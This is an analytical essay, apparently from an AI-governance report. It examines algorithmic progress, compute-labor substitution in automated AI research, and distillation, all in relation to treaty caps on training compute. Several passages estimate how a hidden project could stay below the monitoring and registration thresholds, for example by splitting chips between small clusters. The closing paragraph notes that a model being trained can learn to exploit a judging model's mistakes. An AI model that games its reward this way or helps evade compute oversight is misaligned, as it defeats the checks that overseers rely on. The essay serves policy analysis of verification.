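If f(C) is the same at every scale, one small experiment is enough to measure it. If f(C) grows with C, small experiments make the method look worse than it is, and if f(C) shrinks, they make the method look better than it is.

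In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used this measure to work out where past gains came from. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that figure from the individual improvements behind it.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to see how much worse it becomes. They varied five parts of a small Transformer, including how it encodes word order and the procedure for adjusting its weights. Most of the modern versions gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over the kind of model that preceded the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates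 for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word) brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

The team then trained models of different sizes to see whether any of the gains grew. They compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. For both designs, the loss (a measure of the model's errors) fell with compute according to a simple formula:

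loss − 1.9 = k × C^(−a)

Here 1.9 is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, and k is a constant. The exponent a was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improved faster as compute increased. Setting the two losses equal gives f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the gain from using the Transformer. In the experiments, this gain rose from 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one. Extending the curves to 2017 budgets gives a gain of about 77.

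Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of one other change, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data, also depended on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla scaling laws showed that developers should increase model size and data at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results for some smaller models, but the older one wastes more and more compute as models grow.

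In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at a factor of 3,360 for a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed total when credit is divided in proportion to logarithms, the usual method because gains multiply. At 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same period might be only about 20.

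These numbers are much less certain than they look. The team's largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated their curves to training budgets more than ten thousand times as large. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also had to guess how many developers followed the 2020 rule. LSTMs might have done better at scale if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with Transformers.

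The broad conclusion is more robust, since the two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried. It may even be understated. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts models a fixed gain of 2, while other studies have estimated gains of 7 and 20 that increase with compute. However, Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, and Epoch AI thinks better data might account for most of the measured progress.

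### What a small experiment can get wrong

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried several methods on two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for the same number of steps and compared it with an unmodified model of the same size. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
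|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a Transformer needs, and sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons it makes. When sparse attention was tested on two models, it seemed to double the compute needed to train the smaller one but added almost none for the larger one. Someone who tested only the smaller model would probably have discarded it.

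Sanderson and colleagues call layer normalization and rotary position embedding compute-independent, meaning they help at any scale. They infer that AI would keep improving even if governments froze the supply of chips. But in their experiments, the combined gain from these methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the methods they expected to benefit from scale had still not outperformed the plain model at 110 million parameters. The results are better evidence that small experiments can mislead than that either group of methods behaves as predicted.

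DeepSeek-V3 has also been cited as evidence that good algorithms can make up for restrictions on chips. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, for a version of Llama 3 that performed about the same or worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithms, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if the figure is correct, it equals about 1,300 chips running for 90 days, well beyond what a small group could hide in its office.

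All of these measurements concern pre-training, but much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning. Forethought expects those gains to be scale-dependent too, since a model has to solve some problems before developers have any successes to reward. But nobody has measured f(C) for reinforcement learning, so a violator might find improvements there with little computing, which the pre-training evidence would not predict.

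### A cheap discovery with an expensive payoff

Barnett's estimates suggest that a server is enough for research, while those of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the big gains require scale. The Transformer shows how both can be true. Developing it took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which eight H100s could repeat in an afternoon. Its advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold in the smallest comparisons and, if the extrapolation is right, about 350-fold at the compute budgets of 2023. To get the benefit at today's frontier, a developer might need 160,000 H100s for 90 days. Inspectors who could hardly miss a training run of that size would have had almost no chance of noticing the original discovery.

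A method can be scale-dependent and still stand out in a small experiment, as the Transformer did. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the results in the original paper that it was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as its rivals, so its inventors didn't need a frontier-scale run to learn that they had found something important. Scale-dependence therefore helps the defenders of a training-run cap less than it might appear to.

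Developing the Chinchilla rule took about 1.05 × 10^23 operations, more than 2,000 times as many as inventing the Transformer. A group with eight H100s would have needed about a year to repeat the work. The rule corrected a mistake that earlier researchers had made partly because their models were too small. Gundlach and colleagues think that other useful methods may look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tries them at scale. If so, a limit on compute could prevent some discoveries as well as make others less useful.

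A careful violator could get around part of this problem by training several small models and extending the curves to larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues did this, and their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, older chips that together are about as fast as one H100. Those experiments were enough to show that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, but not whether the total gain at large scale was closer to 500 or to 35,000. They also knew in advance that the Transformer was worth testing. Someone choosing among hundreds of new ideas wouldn't know which were worth testing, and would risk a large run on a method that failed.

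Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a hard cap on training runs would work better than the people who proposed it expected, and governments would have less need to restrict research. Part of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ones becoming more valuable as developers used more compute. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, developers would keep the gains those ideas give at that scale, but the gains would stop growing, and further progress would have to come from new discoveries or better data.

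Under Plan A, the largest training runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035 while the two governments hold back algorithmic progress. More compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. A good version would then be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so researchers would need little skill to see that it was worth pursuing. A research limit that worked at 10^26 operations could therefore fail at 10^30, even if inspectors did their jobs equally well.

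## Whether automated researchers can replace experiments

Human researchers chose and ran nearly all the experiments behind past discoveries, and automated researchers might need a different number of experiments per discovery. Suppose a company has a thousand ideas and enough chips to test ten of them. Automated researchers could study old results to pick the ten most promising ideas, check the code for bugs before each run, and stop a failing run after an hour instead of a week. If this work can replace most experiments, AI could improve much faster inside existing data centers, and inspectors would see no new chips or buildings. If it can't, automated researchers would soon be waiting for chips, and a limit on experiment compute would also limit how much they could speed up progress.

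### The ceiling on thinking alone

Much of the dispute turns on a formula that economists use to describe how two inputs combine:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labor (human or AI), and Y is the pace of algorithmic progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labor, and ρ reflects how easily each can replace the other.

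Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is 0.5 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep costs down will use 0.5% more compute per researcher. When the elasticity is above 1, ρ is positive and labor can replace compute fairly easily. When it is below 1, ρ is negative, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on progress.

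Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the case where ρ is −0.2 and α is 0.5. With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^−0.2)^−5. As L grows, L^−0.2 approaches zero, so Y approaches 0.5^−5, which is 32. In this case, a company with an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could go at most 32 times as fast as today. Even a million times as much labor would make it only 24 times as fast.

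The table applies the same formula to other values of ρ, with α still at 0.5.

| ρ | Elasticity | Speed-up with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

A small change in ρ can greatly change the ceiling on the speed-up but makes little difference early on. If a company increased its research labor tenfold, an observer could hardly distinguish a speed-up of 2.8, which implies a ceiling of 32, from a speed-up of 3.2, which implies no ceiling.

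Forethought treats α as less important, but the ceiling is sensitive to it too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the rest and companies spend their money efficiently, α is about two-thirds. The ceiling at ρ = −0.2 then falls from 32 to less than 8.

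### What four companies' spending suggests

Companies' past choices might reveal ρ. If they bought much more compute per researcher whenever compute became cheaper relative to wages, that would suggest the two can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company's staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training compute in one year.

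Their baseline model uses the formula above and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.61 and implies no ceiling. Their other model replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative elasticities aren't possible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

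The estimates differ because training runs grew quickly. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, so in the baseline model, compute and researchers are substitutes. But the cost of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because frontier training runs kept getting larger. Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know whether they can.

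Their data on research compute are also weak. They had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate also depends on how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it to 0.89, which would imply a ceiling, though a high one of about 325 if α is 0.5.

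### The case for a bottleneck and the replies

Epoch AI has argued that a bottleneck is likely. In a passage that Forethought quotes, it acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, but notes that labor and equipment often complement each other elsewhere in the economy. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, or ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thinks a bottleneck this strong would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

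Forethought doubts that manufacturing studies are a good guide to automated AI research. They typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to equipment changed by a factor of about two, while automated AI research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. A company could also reorganize its research around cheap labor, which might take human managers years but fast AI systems weeks.

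Another argument is that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. A skeptic could answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that the frontier advances as efficiency improves. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is Forethought's best evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because some of the measured progress came from old methods becoming more valuable at larger scales.

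Forethought also thinks a ceiling below 30 is somewhat implausible and a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given everything that researchers could do with unlimited time to think. It concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and estimates a 10–40% chance that AI software improves training efficiency 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Its view of the ceiling comes mainly from conversations with AI researchers, so someone with a different intuition has little reason to accept it.

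Practitioners' guesses also vary. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which suggests they could do without much of it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the program might go five times as fast with ten times the compute. Some of that gain would presumably come from larger training runs, but the guess still suggests that a shortage of chips, rather than of ideas, is holding the team back.

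### When ideas get harder to find

Even if thinking could fully replace experiments, progress might slow as researchers used up the easiest ideas. Economists measure this with the return to research, r, where doubling research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. When AI systems do all the research, efficiency gains also provide more research labor, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

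Epoch AI has its best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every test of a proposed improvement. From this data, Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83, slightly too low for acceleration, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could exceed 1. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but they relied on much thinner data. The Stockfish study measured research effort by the number of tests, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if researchers thought more but ran the same number of tests.

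Forethought starts with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it several times to reach a median of 1.2 for AI research. For example, it raises the figure because better software makes AI smarter as well as cheaper, and lowers it from 4 to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow. The size of that reduction is mostly a guess, and if Forethought had lowered the figure to 2 instead, the final result would have been about 0.8, meaning progress would slow down rather than speed up.

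Forethought used these estimates to simulate what would happen after AI fully automated research. It assumed that each researcher was replaced by 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for a 900-fold increase in labor. In the simulations, algorithmic progress immediately sped up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Forethought concluded that there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

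These simulations set ρ at 0, which Forethought had earlier called probably a bit too high. In the simple formula, 900 times as much labor produces a 30-fold gain if ρ is 0, but only a 10-fold gain if ρ is −0.2. A 10-fold gain is still above Forethought's median for the initial speed-up, so a moderate bottleneck might not prevent a rapid start. The bottleneck would matter more later, when extra labor brought progress closer to the ceiling.

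### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid estimating ρ at all. They asked how much more research a company gets done each time its AI improves, after allowing for any shortage of chips. In their model, AI progress accelerates on its own if

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. They used 6.5 for the gain from better algorithms, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The remaining term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have needed to get 15% more research done after switching to it.

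The actual gain was probably smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over those 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, since the staff were judging their own productivity and labor is only one input to research.

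However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would average 19% a point, above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, it would average 9% a point even if it all came from those eight points. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

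Crossing the threshold once wouldn't guarantee that the acceleration continued. If ρ is negative, each additional researcher contributes less as experiments become scarce. AI might also exhaust the problems it is best at. For example, if a piece of code already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, AI can make it at most twice as fast.

The companies' own measures show that automation is increasing quickly. All of the following figures are self-reported:

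- **Code.** Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of Claude Code, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- **Research decisions.** In April 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.
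- **Compute.** OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

The figure for research decisions is the most relevant to ρ, because better decisions could reduce the number of wasted experiments. But it doesn't show how many experiments those decisions saved, and OpenAI acknowledges that its usage figures don't measure research progress. A 100-fold increase also means that the share started at no more than 1%, and OpenAI hasn't said what the share is now.

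An independent test found less progress. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. They started from a version that people had already improved many times, so few easy gains remained. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to apple-picking robots that have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit.

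More data of the same kind may not settle the argument, because companies have been expanding their staff, experiments and training runs together. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give different teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, then compare how much progress each team makes. Companies could reduce the expense by using AI labor instead of people, which would also let them test much larger increases in labor, where the different values of ρ predict clearly different results. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

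### The chips needed for a thousand agents

Automated researchers also need chips. Companies don't publish how many agents a chip can run, but their prices give a rough upper estimate. OpenAI charges $30 for a million output tokens (pieces of words) from GPT‑5.6 Sol, and $0.50 for a million input tokens that the model has recently processed. If an agent writes 50 tokens a second without stopping and rereads 10 million tokens of its earlier work each hour at the lower price, the writing would cost $5.40 an hour and the rereading $5. The same money would rent about 5.2 H100s at $2 an hour each. A thousand agents would therefore need at most about 5,200 H100s, drawing 7.3 megawatts. The real number is probably lower, because OpenAI's prices also have to cover its other costs and any profit.

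Calculating from the model's size gives a much lower number. A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Companies keep parameter counts secret, but if a model uses 100 billion, an agent writing 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 operations a second. An H100 running at 10% of its full speed could serve ten such agents, so a thousand agents would need about 100 chips.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models. If that memory were spread across 60 million chips, about three times the number Epoch counts today, a thousand agents would need between 350 and 1,800 chips. The chips would be newer, on average, than H100s.

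Even the highest of these estimates is about 3% of the 160,000 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. Satellites could miss a data center running a thousand agents, but the MIRI draft would require its owner to register it. The number of chips needed is also likely to fall. Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023.

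But a thousand agents might not speed up research very much. If a company had 1,000 human researchers and each agent did the work of one person, the agents would double its labor and make progress about 1.4 times as fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that companies will run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. To increase its labor 900-fold, the same company would need 900,000 such agents, which would take between 90,000 and 4.7 million H100s to run. A large company might already own 90,000, but a secret project would have trouble hiding that many.

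### What each value of ρ means for an inspector

If a treaty cuts a company's experiment compute to a tenth, the formula gives how much extra labor the company would need to return to its old pace. It also gives how fast a hidden project could go with unlimited labor but only 1% of the company's pre-treaty experiment compute. Both calculations assume α is 0.5.

| ρ | Labor needed to offset the cut | Fastest pace of the hidden project, compared with the company before the cut |
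|---|---|---|
| −1 | Impossible | 0.02 |
| −0.4 | Impossible | 0.06 |
| −0.2 | 81 times as much | 0.32 |
| −0.1 | 20 times as much | 10 |
| 0 | 10 times as much | No ceiling |
| 0.61 | 2.5 times as much | No ceiling |

If ρ is below about −0.3, no amount of labor can make up for losing 90% of experiment compute. In that case, inspectors could slow progress by limiting the chips used for experiments, however many AI researchers a company had. A small hidden project would be little threat on its own, though it could still use discoveries made elsewhere.

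At −0.2, a company could offset the cut, but only with 81 times as much labor. If it started with the equivalent of 1,000 agents, it would need 81,000, and running them might take between 8,100 and 420,000 H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to count the compute used to run automated researchers as well as the compute used for experiments. A combined limit could still work, since the company would have to take chips from one use to supply the other.

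Between −0.1 and 0, the ceiling is too high to offer much protection. A hidden project with little experiment compute could in theory outpace today's leading companies if it had enough automated researchers. The main constraint would be getting enough chips to run them, so inspectors would have to assume that any large group of unaccounted-for chips might be running automated researchers.

If ρ is as high as Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of 0.61, a limit on experiment compute would do little. A company could offset a 90% cut with 2.5 times as much labor, perhaps by moving some chips from serving customers to running automated researchers. Inspectors could detect this only by finding out what the company's models were working on.

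## How distillation and copied ideas spread progress without a large run

Even if a discovery takes a lot of compute, only the first developer has to use that much. Others can distill that developer's model or copy its methods without a large training run, so a cap on training runs may not stop them even if it would stop the leader.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Suppose a company wants a small model to get better at mathematics. It sends a few hundred thousand problems to the teacher, which writes out its reasoning and an answer to each. The company throws away wrong or unreadable answers, then trains the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time. The student will then tend to work through new problems as the teacher would.

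The company can get more out of each example if it has access to more than the text. Before writing a token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give 90% to "Canberra" and 7% to "Sydney", but a reader sees only the word it picked. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training on text lowers −log q(v) for the token the teacher picked. Training on the full probabilities lowers

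−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Averaged over many samples, the two quantities are equal, so text can in principle teach the student the same things but takes more examples. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can calculate all the probabilities. A paying customer usually gets the text and, at most, the probabilities of a few leading candidates.

### What a copy costs

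DeepSeek used only text to distill its R1 model in January 2025. According to its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected 804,745 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens and were about three-quarters mathematics and programming. It trained six smaller open models on the whole set for two or three passes.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them three times takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.29 × 10^10), or about 2.5 × 10^21 operations.

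The table shows the same calculation for other student models, converted into time on eight H100s at 40% utilization. The scores are percentages of problems solved on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Training operations | Time on 8 H100s | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^20 | 10 hours | 28.9 | 33.8 |
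| Student, 7 billion | 5.4 × 10^20 | 2 days | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4 days | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 | 9 days | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Student, 70 billion | 5.4 × 10^21 | 20 days | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| R1, the teacher | – | – | 79.8 | 71.5 |

Training the 32-billion-parameter student took about a fortieth of the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 operations. The run was also below the monitoring threshold of 10^22, so the model's owner would not have to report it. Trained on the same examples, a student would need about 130 billion parameters to reach the monitoring threshold and 1.3 trillion to reach the limit.

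Scher and colleagues set the post-training limit because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. They accept that governments can't stop people from using those models, but think preventing large modifications is feasible. But distillation can greatly improve a model with few operations. Lowering the limit to 10^21 operations would cover the larger student models, though inspectors would have to enforce it on clusters that nobody has to register.

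Writing the examples can cost more than training on them. At OpenAI's price of $30 per million tokens for GPT‑5.6 Sol, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $130,000, plus the cost of discarded answers. Renting eight H100s for nine days to train on them would cost about $3,500.

These figures leave out the student's original training, which can be very large. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the same formula. A violator can skip this training by downloading a model that someone else has trained.

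### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tried to improve the 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. The resulting model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, while the distilled version solved 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 40.2% and the distilled version scored 57.2%. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would have taken about 6.6 × 10^21 operations, more than two and a half times as many as distillation.

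Other comparisons are less one-sided. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a base model distilled on only 920 of R1's solutions to old AIME problems beat models with the same base that had practiced on tens of thousands of problems. About 15% of the solutions were wrong, and nobody had removed them. If each solution was 10,000 tokens long and the student model read the set five times, eight H100s could do the training in under an hour. But *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that the French company Mistral found a much smaller advantage for distillation, with an average score of 60.7 against 58.9.

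*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. DAPO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests, while one distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. But DAPO was also among the models that lost to the student trained on 920 examples, so which model scores higher depends on the tests and the particular student. Scores above 90% also make it hard to tell good models apart.

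Reinforcement learning may have caught up with distillation on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That would not help inspectors much, because DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on the small model was probably also below the monitoring threshold.

### Copying between companies

In February 2026, three American developers said that others were distilling their models on an industrial scale. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models.

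These are accusations by competitors, but the numbers are plausible. They average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer might have. If every exchange were as long as one of DeepSeek's examples, which is probably an overestimate, training a 32-billion-parameter student on all of them three times would take about 5 × 10^22 operations. That is above the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold but only half of its post-training limit.

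Anthropic also describes distillation as a legitimate technique that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. An inspector who measured only the student's training run couldn't tell whether the copying was authorized. Anthropic traced the copying through customer accounts. That method fails once a model's weights are public, because a copier can then run the teacher on its own chips.

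IFP recommends that the US government help companies resist this kind of copying. Its first priority is tighter control of chip exports, because a small student model gains less from a large teacher, and a company with few chips can't train a large student. DeepSeek's smallest student fits that pattern, but its 70-billion-parameter student did no better on AIME than the one half its size. IFP also wants regulators and Congress to assure companies that they can share information about suspected copiers without breaking antitrust law, and it wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with industry on minimum safeguards.

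IFP estimates from past trends that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier. It also cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the lead over China. If both figures are right, copying cuts the lead roughly in half. The seven-month estimate may be too high, because it comes from an industry that wants protection from copying.

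Labs that use distillation to follow the leaders still need good hardware. According to IFP, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the best current Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips that it rented through cloud services in Thailand. Inspectors who tracked cloud customers might have noticed that run, even if they missed the copying.

### Why methods leak

A developer can also copy the method behind a model. R1's training relied on a technique called group relative policy optimization, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program gives each attempt a reward r. The key step fits on one line:

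advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An older technique needed a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. Anyone who understands the formula can skip the second model, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

Some secrets are short enough to pass on in a remark over lunch. DeepSeek found that the older technique did much worse than the new one when a setting called λ was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly as well when λ was 1. *DeepSeek-R1* also lists approaches that didn't work, including one that scored each step of the model's reasoning and one that borrowed a search method from game-playing programs. A rival that knows about these failures can use its experiment compute for something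 else.

A company can tell when a chip is missing, but it may never learn that a method has leaked, because it still has the method itself. Governments also can't make people forget what they know. Scher includes preventing the spread of algorithms and data among his 28 mechanisms, though he notes that it isn't verification in the usual sense. He guesses that criminalizing forbidden research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Fewer people would then invent methods or pass them on, but methods already published would still be available.

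Developers can also find the same method independently, or learn from rivals without meaning to. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 but did not publish how it trained the model. By January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek acknowledges that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of their abilities. To check whether its method depended on this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model released before o1. After this training, the model solved 22.3% of AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. The method therefore worked without examples of o1's reasoning, but R1 may still have benefited from OpenAI's work.

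Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without having to learn the method or do the training. IFP says well-resourced groups with state backing can already do this, and that AI companies can't currently stop them.

### Catching up and getting ahead

Distillation mostly helps followers catch up. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 all scored below it, and R1 came out of a much larger training effort that inspectors could have looked for. If a treaty stopped frontier models from improving, distillation would help more developers reach the frontier but wouldn't take any of them past it.

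Small copies could still speed up research, because they need fewer chips. On the earlier assumptions, a thousand agents based on a 32-billion-parameter student would need only about 32 H100s, which a violator could divide between two clusters too small to require registration. However, the copies might be worse researchers than the teacher.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own best answers, so the model isn't limited by a teacher's ability. DeepSeek used it to turn DeepSeek-V3's base model into R1-Zero, an early version of R1, which raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek later had an improved version answer a large set of problems, kept the correct answers, and trained the base model on them together with other data. The AIME score rose from 74.0% to 78.1% in that round, while the GPQA score barely changed. Because the training included other data, we can't tell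 how much of the gain came from the model's own answers.

The large improvement took far more compute than distillation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, which match the H100's speed at 16-bit precision. At 20% to 40% utilization, that is 0.7 to 1.5 × 10^23 operations, so the run may or may not have exceeded the MIRI draft's post-training limit. It certainly needed a cluster large enough that the draft would require its owner to register it. Sixteen H100s could do the same number of operations in about nine months, but they have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek-V3's weights alone take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

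R1 is good evidence that a model can improve greatly without a stronger teacher, but weaker evidence that it can surpass the best existing models this way, since R1 only roughly matched o1. DeepSeek thinks further advances may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. On tasks such as writing, where another model judges the result, the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

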